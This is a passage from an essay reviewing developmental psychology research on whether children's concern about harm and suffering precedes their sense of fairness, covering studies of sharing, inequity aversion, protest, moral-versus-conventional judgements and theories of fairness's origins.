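Smith and colleagues think instead that the rule comes to matter more to children as they grow up. When children explained their own sharing, 20% of the three- and four-year-olds whose answers could be classified mentioned fairness or kindness, compared with 81% of the seven- and eight-year-olds. The others mentioned what they wanted. But the children gave these reasons after deciding how many stickers to share. A child who has just kept all four can hardly say that she did it to be fair, so the decisions may have shaped the explanations.

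### Refusing less and refusing more

Researchers call a child's dislike of getting less than someone else "disadvantageous inequity aversion" and dislike of getting more "advantageous inequity aversion". Both can look like fairness, but only the second goes against the child's interest in having more than others.

Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. Two children of similar age sat across from each other at an apparatus that held treats for both. One child could accept or refuse the division. If that child refused, neither got anything. Equal divisions gave each child one treat. Unequal divisions gave the deciding child one treat and the partner four, or the reverse. The researchers counted it as aversion to inequity when children refused unequal divisions more often than equal ones.

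Children in all seven societies refused to get less than another child, by four to six years of age in the United States and Canada but only by ten in a Maya village in Mexico. Children in the United States, Canada and Uganda also refused to get more than another child, but several years later. Earlier research in the West had found that children began to do this at about eight. Children in India, Mexico, Peru and Senegal did not refuse to get more at the ages tested, though Blake and colleagues note that they might start to in adolescence or adulthood.

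A child who turns down one treat to stop another child from getting four could be objecting to an unfair division, or she could just hate to fall behind. Wynn and colleagues describe experiments that point to rivalry, because children rejected equal divisions in order to get more than another child. Most children under seven preferred two items for themselves and one for the other child to two each. Many even gave up an item to stay ahead, preferring one for themselves and none for the other child to two each.

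Refusing the larger share is better evidence of fairness than refusing the smaller one, but in this game it also means giving up four treats instead of one. Some of the delay may come from this larger loss. If the child were offered one treat and the partner none, a child who refused the larger share would also lose only one treat.

The cultural differences have several possible explanations. Western parents and teachers may press children harder to treat others equally. The Ugandan children's schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, which fits this explanation, but Blake and colleagues have no direct evidence for it. They also suggest that trade with strangers strengthens norms of equal division. In the Mexican village, the children in most pairs already knew each other, so they may have felt less rivalry.

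Vaish and Tomasello object that most of these games give children a windfall. They think fairness evolved among people who hunted and gathered together and then had to divide what they got. Three-year-olds are more likely to split a reward equally if they earned it by working together than if an adult gave it to them. In one study, preschoolers who had worked together refused to get more than their partner, as well as to get less. Children can therefore give up an advantage to be fair well before seven or eight, but at first they seem to need a partner who helped earn the reward.

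### When comfort is expensive

Most tests of concern require the child to give up almost nothing. A child can comfort someone with a pat on the arm, but has to give up stickers to share them equally. Comparing comforting at age two with equal sharing at age seven therefore confuses the difference between concern and fairness with a difference in how much the child must give up. In *Testing the bounds of compassion in young children*, Kirby, Kirkland and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which four- and five-year-olds had to give something up to relieve distress.

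The child and a puppet each did a puzzle or a similar task to win a sticker. The child had exactly enough pieces, and the puppet was two short. The puppet grew more and more upset and finally said it was about to cry. The child could give it the missing pieces, but then she couldn't finish her own task or win her sticker.

In the first experiment, about three of the 20 children in this situation helped in at least one of three games. When children got their sticker before the puppet's distress, so that they lost nothing by helping, 8 of 20 did, and children helped sooner and more often. In the second experiment, the experimenter told half of the children that they could share and that the game was not a competition. Of these 20 children, 9 helped, compared with 3 of the 20 who were not told this.

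Whether helping requires a sacrifice clearly matters, but it is not the whole explanation, since most children did not help even when it required none. Some may have thought that helping was against the rules. The results are also noisy. Kirby and colleagues repeated the basic version, in which helping required a sacrifice, in every experiment, and between 15% and 48% of children helped.

Children could also have consoled the puppet without giving up anything, but across the five experiments they did so in only 45 of the 587 games in which they did not help. In the one experiment where some children played with an adult instead of a puppet, those children were no more consoling. This is surprising if comforting is well established by age three. The children may have thought a lost sticker was a poor reason to cry, or the parallel tasks may have made them see the other player as a rival.

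Having to make a sacrifice does not always deter children from helping. In *Direct cost does not impact on young children’s spontaneous helping behavior*, nearly all the children helped an unfamiliar adult, whether or not they had to give something up. But that adult needed practical help, not comfort. In Svetlova's experiment, toddlers were less willing to relieve an adult's need when they had to hand over something of their own.

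Kirby and colleagues measured whether children gave up their pieces for a crying puppet, but did not ask whether they *should*, so we can't tell whether concern has the same knowledge–behaviour gap as fairness. Four-year-olds who said yes but kept the pieces would show the same gap as with stickers, while those who said no and kept them would be following their own rule. A direct comparison would ask the same child to give up the same stickers, once for someone who is crying and once for someone who merely has fewer. Without that comparison, there is no good evidence that preschoolers will give up more to relieve suffering than to make shares equal.

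### Protest on someone else's behalf

Children can treat a rule as binding without following it themselves, and one sign of this is objecting when others break it. Vaish, Missana and Tomasello tested this in 2011 by having a child and two puppets each make a picture or a sculpture. One puppet left, and the other began to destroy the absent puppet's work. Three-year-olds protested, and about a quarter of them used general language such as "You can't do that", rather than saying only that they did not want it to happen. In pilot work, two-year-olds hardly protested.

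In a similar study, one puppet threatened to take or throw away another puppet's belongings. Three-year-olds objected, but two-year-olds did so only when the puppet threatened their own belongings. Two-year-olds were therefore able and willing to protest, so limited language alone does not explain their silence about other people's property.

Vaish and Tomasello report that three-year-olds also protest, as bystanders, when someone divides things unequally. Children thus begin to protest at harm and at unfairness at the same age when tested with similar methods. This is the closest to a fair comparison of the two as obligations, and it does not support the view that concern about harm comes first.

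This comparison is rough because different experiments tested the two kinds of protest. The evidence about two-year-olds comes from the studies of destruction and theft, so a small difference in age could have gone unnoticed. The harm in those studies was damage to a drawing or loss of property, and the victim was often out of the room. These studies therefore don't test whether children protest earlier when somebody is visibly in pain.

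The change at age three may have less to do with harm or fairness than with rules in general. In another experiment, a puppet said it would "dax", a made-up word for a game, and then did something different from what the child had learned to call daxing. Most three-year-olds corrected it, although nobody had lost anything. Two-year-olds sometimes objected too, but they almost always gave orders instead of stating a rule.

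Three-year-olds protest more when a member of their own group breaks a convention than when an outsider does, but they protest equally when either causes harm. This suggests that they already see conventions as belonging to a group and the rule against harm as applying to everyone. Vaish and Tomasello do not report the same comparison for unequal division.

### Permission and obligation

Protest shows that a child minds when someone breaks a rule. To work out whether someone has broken it, the child needs a deontic concept, such as "must" or "may". In 1996, Paul Harris and María Núñez told three- and four-year-olds about a rule with a condition, for example that a girl must wear an apron if she paints. The children then saw four pictures, of the girl painting or not painting, with or without the apron, and had to pick the one in which she was being naughty. Most chose the picture of her painting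 without the apron over the one in which she had no apron but wasn't painting, so they understood that the rule applied only when she was painting.

Denise Cummins (1996) used a harder task, in which children had to decide what to check. Some toy mice were inside a house and some were outside, and only some of them squeaked when squeezed. If all squeaky mice *must* stay in the house, only squeezing the mice outside can reveal a violation. Three- and four-year-olds chose these mice more often when they heard the sentence as a rule than when they heard it as a claim that might be false. The logic is the same in both cases, so children of this age seem to find it easier to reason about what must be done than about what is true.

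Children can also keep track of rules that change. Vaish and Tomasello describe games in which a child and an adult agree that a wooden block is soap. Three-year-olds objected when a puppet pretended to eat the block. If the players later agreed that the block was a sandwich, the children objected when the puppet used it as soap.

These experiments indicate that children have a working grasp of obligation at three or four. They do not show whether children apply it first to suffering or to fairness, because neither Harris and Núñez nor Cummins asked about hitting or sharing. A child who can apply a rule about aprons can presumably apply one about fair shares, if she thinks there is such a rule.

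### Moral judgement at three

Dahl and Killen hold that infants have only precursors of morality. In their constructivist account, children build morality by reflecting on what happens to them and around them, including being helped, being hurt and hurting others. Morality is therefore neither innate nor copied from adults, and children sometimes reject what adults tell them. Like Turiel, Dahl and Killen count both welfare and fairness as moral matters. They date children's first moral judgements about both to age three or four.

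Some researchers think that toddlers help because they enjoy joining in, not because they think they should. One-year-olds who help in one trial often play instead in the next, even when helping would take almost no effort. During the months when they become more helpful, they also hit and kick people more, sometimes for no apparent reason and without seeming angry. This behavior makes it hard to credit them with a general concern for other people's welfare. But adults who sincerely believe in kindness are inconsistent too, so unreliable helping is weaker evidence against such concern than it may seem.

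Wynn and colleagues disagree about infancy. They think babies have a moral sense and that fairness is a concept "ready to be activated by experience". Their case relies on babies' preference for helpers, which ManyBabies 4 did not find. Yet they describe young children as selfish and biased towards their own group, and they credit culture and reasoning with much of what is impressive in adult morality. Vaish and Tomasello take a middle position. They call toddlers' sympathy and sense of equality truly moral, but think toddlers apply them only to particular people and that general norms appear at about age three. All three camps can accept that something important changes around then, and much of their dispute is over whether to call what comes before "moral".

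The age of three or four is also approximate. In *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims*, 24 four- and five-year-olds heard a puppet make a mistake, such as calling a spoon a cat. The experimenter had warned that a mistake would make another puppet lose its gems in one case and would move a ball of paper in the other. On average, children judged the mistake worse when it would make the other puppet lose its gems, but only 8 of the 24 individually rated it worse. Children may condemn hitting at three and still take years to apply the same concern to less direct harms.

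The age also depends on which duty researchers ask about. In the interviews that found judgements about welfare at age three, researchers mostly asked whether it is wrong to hurt someone. For the duty to *relieve* suffering, Dahl and Killen can say only that children judge helping as right or wrong by eight, and probably earlier. In Smith and colleagues' study, three- and four-year-olds already said that they should give away about half of their stickers. The earlier evidence for a duty to do something, rather than to avoid doing something, is therefore about fairness. This may only be because researchers have asked young children about sharing more often than about comforting.

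The constructivist view would be in doubt if two-year-olds objected to harm or unfair sharing on behalf of a stranger and kept objecting after an adult had allowed it. So far, two-year-olds say almost nothing when one puppet wrecks another's picture, which supports Dahl and Killen. Surian and colleagues propose testing whether infants distinguish duty from generosity, and the results could count against Dahl and Killen. But Dahl and Killen could reply that a reaction is not a judgement. To make their claim testable in infancy, they would have to say in advance what behaviour in a child who cannot yet talk would change their minds.

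The claim that judgements about harm and fairness appear together is easier to test. It would be false if children who were asked the same questions about both said that hitting is wrong even if adults allow it, but did not yet say the same of unfair sharing. There is already some evidence against it, since the four-year-olds in Yucel and colleagues' study rated unequal taking no worse than a breach of convention.

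## What do studies find that test harm and fairness in the same children?

Most of the ages given so far come from different children who took different tests. A few psychologists have instead asked the same children the same questions about hitting and about unequal shares. If a child misunderstands the rating scale, or calls everything bad to please the interviewer, this affects her answers about both, so these studies are the best evidence on whether children judge harm and unfairness differently. Infants can't answer these questions, so the studies cover moral judgement and not the first signs of concern.

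### Chalk, hitting and pyjamas

Because Turiel's definition already makes unfair sharing a moral wrong, researchers have often grouped it with hitting without checking whether children do the same. Yucel, Drell and colleagues (2022), in *Young children do not perceive distributional fairness as a moral norm*, checked this in two preregistered studies of American children, most of whom were White. In the first study, the 96 children's answers did not show the usual distinction between moral and conventional violations, so the researchers could not test which kind unfairness resembled. The second study used an improved design with 94 children aged four, six and eight.

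This time the four-year-olds rated hitting and similar acts as worse than unequal taking, but they rated unequal taking about the same as wearing pyjamas, a breach of convention. The six- and eight-year-olds rated unequal taking as worse than wearing pyjamas but not as bad as hitting. On this measure, then, concern for harm comes before concern for fairness. Nobody tested five-year-olds, so the ratings of unequal taking could have changed at any time between four and six.

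Yucel and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026, in the study with the chalk. Sixty-two four-year-olds each watched 16 short recordings in random order over a video call. Four recordings showed harm, such as hitting; four showed one child taking more of something than another child did; four showed conventional breaches, such as wearing pyjamas or walking away during story time; and four showed ordinary or polite acts, such as saying "thank you".

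The researchers reversed the scale for their analysis, so that 9 meant "very, very bad". Unequal taking averaged 6.9, which matches the point the children had learned to call "very bad". Four-year-olds are clearly not indifferent to unfairness, but they also disapproved of wearing pyjamas.

The table shows how far apart the ratings were, estimated roughly from the reported test statistics. It sets ordinary acts at 0 and harmful acts at 100. The "equality" group heard only that one child took more, while the "merit" group also heard that the children had worked equally hard.

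| Kind of act | Equality group (30 children) | Merit group (32 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or polite | 0 | 0 |
| Conventional breach | 80 | 86 |
| Unequal taking | 85 | 82 |
| Harm | 100 | 100 |

Four-year-olds thought all three kinds of misbehaviour were bad and harm was somewhat worse than the other two. The gap between harm and unequal taking was statistically significant in both groups. The gap between unequal taking and conventional breaches was not, and its direction differed between the groups.

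A gap that is not statistically significant could still be real. But when I combine the two groups, the data are consistent with unequal taking being at most about two fifths of the way from conventional breaches to harm.

The lack of a significant difference therefore rules out the possibility that four-year-olds see unequal taking as nearly as bad as hitting.

### Permission and grouping

Two further questions were meant to test whether children see unfairness as a moral matter, however serious they think it is. In one, whenever a child in the equality group called an act bad, a recorded voice asked whether it would be okay if the teacher allowed it. The children said that 70% of harmful acts, 68% of unequal taking and 64% of conventional breaches would still not be okay. These figures do not differ reliably. Since the answers did not separate harmful acts from conventional breaches, they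 cannot show which of the two unfairness resembles.

The children then saw pictures of the four harmful acts on one side of the screen and the four conventional breaches on the other, and chose where the unfair acts belonged. In the equality group, 13 of 30 put them with the harmful acts, as did 15 of 32 in the merit group. The combined share was 45% (95% confidence interval about 33% to 58%), so four-year-olds have no strong shared view. Some children may have had firm but opposite opinions, or all of them may have been guessing. Most could not explain their choice. Yucel and colleagues point out that a child who thinks unfairness belongs with neither set of acts had no way to say so.

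The grouping question gave odd results with older children as well. In the 2022 study, most six-year-olds grouped unfairness with the harmful acts, but eight-year-olds showed no consistent pattern, although both ages rated unfairness worse than a conventional breach. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that children simply come to see fairness as more of a moral matter as they get older. The seriousness ratings are more consistent and deserve more weight.

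### Equal work, unequal chalk

Yucel and colleagues expected children in the merit group to judge unequal taking more harshly. These children heard, for example, that both characters "helped the same amount to bring the chalk outside" before one took more. The other character had lost something she had earned, which might make the wrong easier to see.

Unequal taking averaged almost the same in both groups, 6.91 in the merit group and 6.89 in the equality group. The confidence interval was roughly 0.6 points either way, so a large effect is unlikely, but a modest one could have gone undetected.

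This is surprising given that three-year-olds share a reward more equally after working for it together. Perhaps children think a partner they have worked with deserves a share but do not apply the same idea to strangers in a video. Hearing a sentence about carrying chalk is also a much weaker experience than carrying it. Because both characters worked equally hard, dividing the reward by merit would give the same result as dividing it equally, so the study doesn't show whether four-year-olds think that a harder worker deserves more.

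### Telling children that the victim is sad

Yucel and Vaish (2026), in *The role of harm salience on children’s and adults’ perceptions of unfairness*, added information about harm instead of effort. Some participants heard only about the unequal taking, while others also heard how it affected the child who got less, for example that she was sad. Both four-year-olds and adults rated unfairness as more serious when they heard about the harm.

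Yucel's summary of her dissertation describes an earlier version of the study, with 66 four-year-olds and 211 adults whose average age was 19. The researchers randomly assigned participants to unfair stories with or without added harm and kept the other stories the same. Without the added harm, children rated unfairness as less bad than hitting and the same as breaking a convention. With it, they rated unfairness as badly as hitting.

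That result is weak evidence that mentioning sadness made children see unfairness as a moral wrong. The children who heard about the sadness also rated conventional breaches, such as wearing pyjamas, no differently from hitting, even though those stories hadn't changed. The direct comparison between the two groups' ratings of unfairness is better evidence, and it did show a significant difference (p = 0.03). But this is one modest result from 66 children, and it needs repeating.

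The experiment also lacks a control, because the researchers added sadness to the unfair stories but not to the conventional ones. If they had said that the teacher was sad about the pyjamas, children might have judged the pyjamas more harshly too. The experiment shows that a visible victim makes unfairness seem worse, but not that children had been treating unfairness as a convention because they overlooked its victim.

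If ratings varied as much in the sadness experiment as in the merit study, sadness raised them by about 0.7 points and effort by about 0.02. With samples this small, those two effects are not clearly different. Yucel and colleagues suggest that sadness worked and effort did not because sadness draws attention to a victim, whereas effort only tells children who deserves what, but the difference they are explaining may not exist. An experiment that randomly assigned children to hear about sadness, effort or neither would be a much better test of whether the effects differ.

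Accounts of the adults' results conflict. A Michigan State University summary, *Unfairness isn’t morally wrong to preschoolers (or adults) in most cases* (DeJong, 2026), says that adults rated unfairness alongside social violations whether or not they heard about the harm. The journal article reports that adults, like children, rated unfairness as more serious when they heard about the harm. In the dissertation, adults' ratings shifted in the same direction, but the change just missed significance (p = 0.057). The article is the better source for its own results, so hearing about the harm probably does shift adults' ratings, though not by much.

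The university's summary may have confused rating with grouping. Most adults put unfairness with the conventional breaches when they had to choose a group. But in the dissertation they rated it worse than those breaches, with or without the added harm, and less bad than hitting. Six- and eight-year-olds gave the same order.

Other research also suggests that people do not simply come to see unfairness as being as serious as harm as they grow up. In *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization*, people thought it more important to avoid harming others than to avoid being unfair or breaking a convention. They also saw fair behaviour as less intrinsically motivating than following conventions. If adults still rank unfairness below harm, the same ranking in a four-year-old is not necessarily a sign of immaturity.

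### A smaller wrong or a different kind of wrong?

Taking extra chalk may be a smaller wrong than hitting someone. A moral wrong can also seem less serious than a breach of convention. Many people would think it worse to attend a funeral in pyjamas, which only breaks a convention, than to break a promise to water a neighbour's plants, which is a moral wrong. A four-year-old could likewise think it morally wrong to take more than an equal share and still rate it no worse than wearing pyjamas to school.

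The stories make this objection stronger because chalk is pleasant to have but easy to do without, and the greedy child always left some for the other one. Yucel and colleagues accept that children might respond differently to more important goods or to a child who takes everything. Nine-month-olds looked longer when one puppet got both cookies but not when the split was three to one. This suggests that getting nothing matters in particular, and the chalk study did not include such a case.

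Low stakes do not explain the change with age as easily, because the six- and eight-year-olds also judged everyday cases of unequal taking and rated them worse than conventional breaches. Children may come to take unfairness more seriously as they get older, or they may come to see conventional breaches, such as the pyjamas case, as less serious.

Researchers could vary how serious an act is within both harm and fairness. Children might judge a light shove and a hard punch, then taking one extra stick of chalk and taking another child's entire lunch. If four-year-olds thought taking the lunch was worse than the shove, the usual ranking would mostly reflect the choice of stories. If they still rated taking the lunch no worse than wearing pyjamas, the case for a real delay in judgements about fairness would be much stronger.

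The 2022 and 2026 studies are also limited because they tested only American children. Blake and colleagues found large differences between societies in whether children refuse the bigger share, and Yucel and colleagues expect culture to affect judgements too. Where people care less about equal division, unequal taking might seem even milder, which could widen the gap between harm and fairness. Where food is scarce and families depend on sharing it, children might condemn a greedy child earlier and more harshly than an American four-year-old does, which could narrow the gap or reverse the order.

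### Harm that children can see

Ball, Smetana and Sturge-Apple (2017), in *Following My Head and My Heart*, suggest that the order arises because a child can see that a punch hurts but has to infer that unfairness does. To see why grabbing a toy is harmful, she must realise that the other child wanted it, and until about age four her own wish for the toy makes this difficult. She also has to infer that name-calling hurts, because the hurt is in the victim's mind.

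Earlier interview studies fit this account. Ball and colleagues cite research in which almost all preschoolers said physical harm was wrong, but they disagreed with one another about psychological harm and unfairness. *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims* reports that children develop some understanding of hurtful speech between the ages of three and five. In *There Are No Band-Aids for Emotions*, children judged emotional harm more severely, relative to physical harm, as they got older, while their views of physical harm stayed fairly stable.

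Ball and colleagues tested 108 children aged about three and a half, from a medium-sized city in the north-eastern United States. The children judged pictures of physical harm (hitting and shoving), psychological harm (teasing and name-calling), unfairness (stealing a snack and grabbing a toy) and conventional breaches (eating spaghetti with fingers and calling one's mother by her first name). The table shows their average answers on scales from 1 to 3. The middle column combines answers on whether the act would be wrong if a parent allowed it, if there were no rule, and if someone changed the rule.

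| Kind of act | How bad | Wrong whatever the rules | Deserved punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 2.51 | 2.34 | 2.53 |
| Psychological harm | 2.42 | 2.31 | 2.42 |
| Unfairness | 2.35 | 2.24 | 2.43 |
| Conventional breach | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.28 |

Children rated physical harm as significantly worse than unfairness, but the difference was only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Psychological harm did not differ significantly from either. On the other two measures, the three kinds of moral violation did not differ reliably.

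These children were a year younger than those in the chalk study, yet they appear to have rated unfairness as worse than breaking a convention. By a rough calculation from the published averages and correlations, the difference is nearly three standard errors, so it's unlikely to be due to chance. The obvious explanation is that stealing a snack, unlike taking more chalk, deprives someone of something they owned. Studies that call both acts "unfairness" can therefore reach different conclusions about when children begin to take it seriously.

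Unlike the children in the chalk study, the younger children also distinguished moral violations from conventional ones when asked about rules and permission. Ball and colleagues had more than three times as many children answer these questions, and they used three questions with graded answers instead of one with two options. The chalk study's null result about the teacher's permission is therefore more likely to have come from an insensitive measure than from four-year-olds' inability to tell the difference.

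If physical harm is obvious to everyone but other harms take some sensitivity to notice, more empathic children should judge the less visible harms more severely than less empathic children do, and physical harm about the same. To test this explanation, Ball and colleagues scored each child's empathic concern in a staged accident and averaged the score with the mother's ratings of her child's empathy.

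More empathic children rated psychological harm as worse. The link between empathy and ratings of unfairness was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance, and there was no link for physical harm. Self-distress, or how upset children themselves became at someone's pain, was unrelated to their judgements.

However, the results disappeared when the researchers used only the observations or only the mothers' ratings. Another prediction failed too. If understanding that other people can hold false beliefs helps children infer hidden harm, it should matter for judgments about psychological harm and unfairness but not about hitting. Instead, this understanding was most clearly linked to judging physical harm wrong whatever the rules. The study gives only mixed support to the idea that children see harm but infer unfairness, although the idea is plausible and fits the general order of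 the ratings.

There is better evidence that visible victims hold children's attention. In *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, Yucel, Hepach and Vaish (2020) tracked the gaze and pupil size of three-year-olds, four-year-olds and students. Hoemann (2022) explains in *No fair! How children understand and react to violations of fairness norms* that participants of all ages looked more at the victim of a moral violation than at a bystander to a conventional one, and their pupils widened more. A natural next step would be to show the same participants an unequal division. If the children looked less at the person who received the smaller share than at the victim of an attack, that would support Ball and colleagues' account.

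Older children treat unequal division more like a moral wrong. Smetana and Ball (2017), in *Young Children’s Moral Judgments, Justifications, and Emotion Attributions in Peer Relationship Contexts*, interviewed 160 children aged four to nine about physical harm, psychological harm and unequal distribution. Whether the victim was a friend, an acquaintance, a disliked child or a bully, children generally said that these acts would be wrong regardless of the rules or what adults said, and they mostly gave reasons about welfare and fairness. But the children averaged just over six years old, and the stories included no breaches of convention for comparison. The results are consistent with children seeing unfairness as a moral wrong by middle childhood, but they don't settle what four-year-olds think.

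### "Help me" and "it's not fair"

Researchers can also use recorded speech to compare care and fairness with one method, without questioning children. Ramezani and colleagues analysed about a million utterances, most of them by caretakers. They used a dictionary of around 2,000 moral words, sorted into care, fairness, authority, loyalty and purity, and trained their software on 1,371 utterances that adults had labelled.

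At age one, words about care and harm made up more than 95% of children's moral language. Words about fairness and cheating became more common with age and passed 10% by age six. This order matches the seriousness ratings. But shares of moral talk don't show when a concern begins, because a one-year-old has few words and "help" is much more useful to her than "fair".

The word "help" also makes the count less reliable, and not only in "help me". A child who says "help Carrie wash dish", another of the paper's examples, may just want to join in. Care's early lead would survive even a large correction for such cases, but its later lead might not. If nine out of ten care and harm utterances showed no concern for anyone else, the remaining tenth would still outnumber all other moral talk at age one. By age six, it would be smaller than the share for fairness.

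Ramezani and colleagues checked whether the order merely reflects the ages at which children usually learn the words. They conclude that it does not, noting that fairness words appear earlier than loyalty words even though children typically learn the two sets at similar ages. This is good evidence about fairness and loyalty, but it is less useful for comparing care and fairness, because "help" and "hug" may simply be easier words than "fair" and "cheating".

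A dictionary can also miss talk about fairness. One caretaker said "sweetheart one's enough", which is about taking a fair share but contains no word for fairness. Children's use of words such as "mine" peaks at age two, and their use of these words in moral contexts peaks at three. The software assigned more of children's moral talk about property to care and harm than to fairness. But one two-year-old's "No, that's mine" sounds more like a claim about who should have what than a concern about anyone's suffering. If such claims counted as fairness talk, fairness would appear earlier and make up a larger share of children's moral talk.

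The words "should" and "must" come closer to showing a concept of obligation. Children used them more often as they grew older, though much less than their caretakers did. In moral contexts, both groups used them most often when talking about care and harm. This is some evidence that children hear and talk more about obligations concerning harm than about those concerning fair shares. But care and harm dominate their moral talk overall, which may be the only reason these words appear there most often.

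Children may also be repeating what they hear, since caretakers' speech showed a similar order. However, caretakers talked more about fairness, while children talked more about cheating and said "it's not fair" more often than they called anything fair. This fits the experiments in which children objected to getting less than others several years before they objected to getting more.

Ramezani and colleagues also used the conversations to train 48 simple text classifiers, some on children's speech and some on caretakers', with more data added for each year of age. They then tested whether the classifiers could identify which tweets, Reddit comments and short statements about social norms were morally relevant, and which of the five concerns they involved. The classifiers performed better than chance, and about as well as similar classifiers trained on adults' moral language.

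The classifiers learned to predict the labels that adults attach to sentences, not to judge whether an act is wrong. Their overall scores combine all five concerns, so they don't show whether care is easier to learn than fairness. The children's speech also contained far more examples of care. Training classifiers on equal numbers of care and fairness sentences, and measuring how many of each they need, would at least compare how easily software learns to recognise the two in text.

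## Does fairness grow out of concern for suffering?

Four-year-olds judge hitting to be worse than taking more chalk than another child, and they judge taking more chalk more harshly when they hear that the other child is sad. Perhaps children start with a concern for suffering and extend it to unfairness as they come to see whom it hurts. Or perhaps they have a separate sense of fairness, and a sad victim makes any wrong seem worse.

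A child could use her concern for suffering to work out which divisions are fair, or that concern could only make her care about a rule she got from somewhere else. The first possibility faces a difficulty. Suppose one child has six sticks of chalk and cries for a seventh, while another has two and plays happily. Concern for suffering favours giving the next stick to the child who is crying, but equality favours giving it to the other. A child who wants to divide the chalk fairly has to compare the two shares, which she can't do just by noticing who is crying.

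### From distress to justice

Martin Hoffman, whose stages of empathy lead from contagious crying to concern, thought that principles of justice, such as equal pay for equal work, are cold and abstract by themselves. They become "hot" when people connect them with empathy for someone who has lost out. Parents help children make this connection. When a father says "Look, you made him cry", his daughter links what she did to the other child's distress and feels guilty, and she comes to associate some of that feeling with the rule she broke. On this account, people care about equal pay because of empathy, but they may learn what equal pay is in some other way.

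In their review of the social brain, Chen and colleagues think that feeling for others leads children to help and share, and that this will "inevitably lead to notions such as justice". They do not explain how helping and sharing lead to ideas of justice, and a toddler can hand someone a cracker without comparing how many each person has.

Empathy is also partial. Chen and colleagues describe rats that freed trapped cage-mates but left strangers of another strain in their cages, unless the two had lived together. They warn that empathy can lead to wrongdoing when it serves only one's relatives or oneself. Fairness requires impartiality, which has to come from something other than empathy.

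The psychologist James Blair proposed a simpler mechanism, based on the way many animals stop attacking when their opponent submits. He suggested that a sad face or a cry has a similar effect on people. If a child hits someone and sees tears, the tears upset her, and she comes to associate that feeling with hitting, until even the thought of hitting is unpleasant. Her reaction comes from the tears and not from the teacher, so she thinks hitting is wrong even when the teacher allows it. Wearing pyjamas doesn't make anyone cry, so she thinks it is wrong only when a rule forbids it.

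Another's distress can stop an act without any judgement that the act is wrong. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food stopped when the lever also shocked a neighbouring rat, but they presumably did not think that pressing it was wrong. Blair's mechanism therefore needs something more to produce such a judgement. If the mechanism applies to fairness at all, a child should come to see taking more than others as wrong only after noticing that it upsets people. That would explain why she condemns hitting more strongly at first.

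Decety and Cowell (2017), in *Interpersonal harm aversion as a necessary foundation for morality*, argue that children could not develop morality without an aversion to harm between people. In their account, infants first evaluate others and dislike antisocial characters. Later, children understand that harmful acts cause suffering, and then they learn rules that can depend on the situation and culture. This supports the view that concern for suffering comes first less than it seems to, because the early aversion comes before any understanding of suffering. Decety and Cowell add that the aversion does not necessarily stop a child from hurting people. Much of the evidence for it also comes from studies reporting that infants prefer helpers, a preference that ManyBabies 4 did not find.

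Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein make the broadest claim, that people judge an act to be wrong when they see someone intentionally harming a vulnerable victim, and tend to imagine a victim when none is obvious. On their view, people think taking extra chalk is wrong because they see it as harming the child who gets less. Surian and colleagues treat fairness and harm as separate principles in their 2025 review, but they suspect that people may automatically perceive unfair divisions as harmful.

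This theory fits the finding that a sad victim makes unfairness seem worse. Its weakness is that "harm" can cover almost anything. Suppose two children have two cookies each, and then one gets a third. The other child has lost nothing and is worse off only by comparison. Anyone who sees her as a victim is already comparing shares, so harm cannot explain where the comparison came from.

### A rule plus a feeling

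The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks that moral judgement requires both a body of rules and a feeling. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) summarises his view. People learn moral and conventional rules from others, but they have an inborn tendency to react emotionally to certain outcomes, such as suffering. Rules against acts with those outcomes seem moral, and other rules seem conventional. A feeling alone is not enough, since an earthquake can upset people without anyone having done wrong. But without the feeling, a rule against hurting people would seem merely conventional, like a rule about pyjamas.

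Nichols asked people about etiquette rules against disgusting acts, which cause strong feelings but hurt nobody. American children judged that breaking these rules was serious, and that it was wrong whatever the authorities said and wrong in other places too. College students agreed, except about other places. So disgust can lead people to judge a breach of etiquette much as they would a moral wrong, without any concern for suffering.

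Nichols's view fits the four-year-olds' judgments well. If it is right, a child who knows the rule about equal shares but feels little for the person with less chalk will treat unequal taking much like wearing pyjamas. She will judge it more harshly if she hears that the person is sad. Both predictions held, although the evidence that hearing about sadness made the judgments harsher is modest.

Children refuse to get less than others years before they refuse to get more, so "it's not fair" may at first express their own anger or envy rather than concern for others. A child could learn a fairness rule from adults, care about it because she hates getting less, and only later feel for other people who get less.

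### Partners who could swap roles

Michael Tomasello gives sympathy and fairness different origins. Sympathy is simpler and more basic, and Protevi's *Outline of Michael Tomasello, A Natural History of Human Morality* traces it to the way mammals care for their young. Fairness developed when early humans began to forage together and came to depend on their partners. Tomasello writes in Scientific American that these partners understood they could, in principle, take on any role. If either hunter could have chased the animal while the other waited with the spear, neither has an obvious claim to more of the meat, and each can see the other as equally deserving.

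*Précis of a natural history of human morality* (2018) describes the result as an orientation that puts "we" above "me". Tomasello (2019) also discusses an older contrast, found in the philosopher David Hume, between virtues that rest directly on natural motives such as sympathy and "artificial" virtues such as justice, which do not. Sympathy therefore comes before fairness in Tomasello's account, but fairness does not derive from it.

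If Tomasello is right, working together should make children fairer even when nobody is upset, and it does make them share more equally. Vaish and Tomasello also describe a study in which three-year-olds judged someone who shared equally to be nicer than someone who kept more, but only when the giver and receiver had earned the goods together.

However, joint work may lead children to share more equally by making them more sympathetic. In another study, three-and-a-half-year-olds were more likely to help another child get a reward if they had earned their own reward by working with that child. Researchers could measure both concern and sharing in the same children after joint work. If the children shared more equally without becoming more concerned about their partners, that would support Tomasello's view.

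Infants who expect equal shares at nine months are a problem for this account, because they have hardly worked with anyone. Surian and colleagues think that such early expectations count against theories that emphasise interaction with peers. Tomasello could answer that an infant who expects equal shares does not yet think that partners owe them to each other. That reply is reasonable, but it does not explain where the expectation comes from.

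### Separate roots

Researchers who believe in a "moral core" think that evolution gave infants several moral principles. Renée Baillargeon and her colleagues list fairness, harm avoidance, authority, and support for one's group. Surian and colleagues think that fairness and harm avoidance emerge at about the same time, in the first year of life. If so, children don't need to build fairness from concern about harm.

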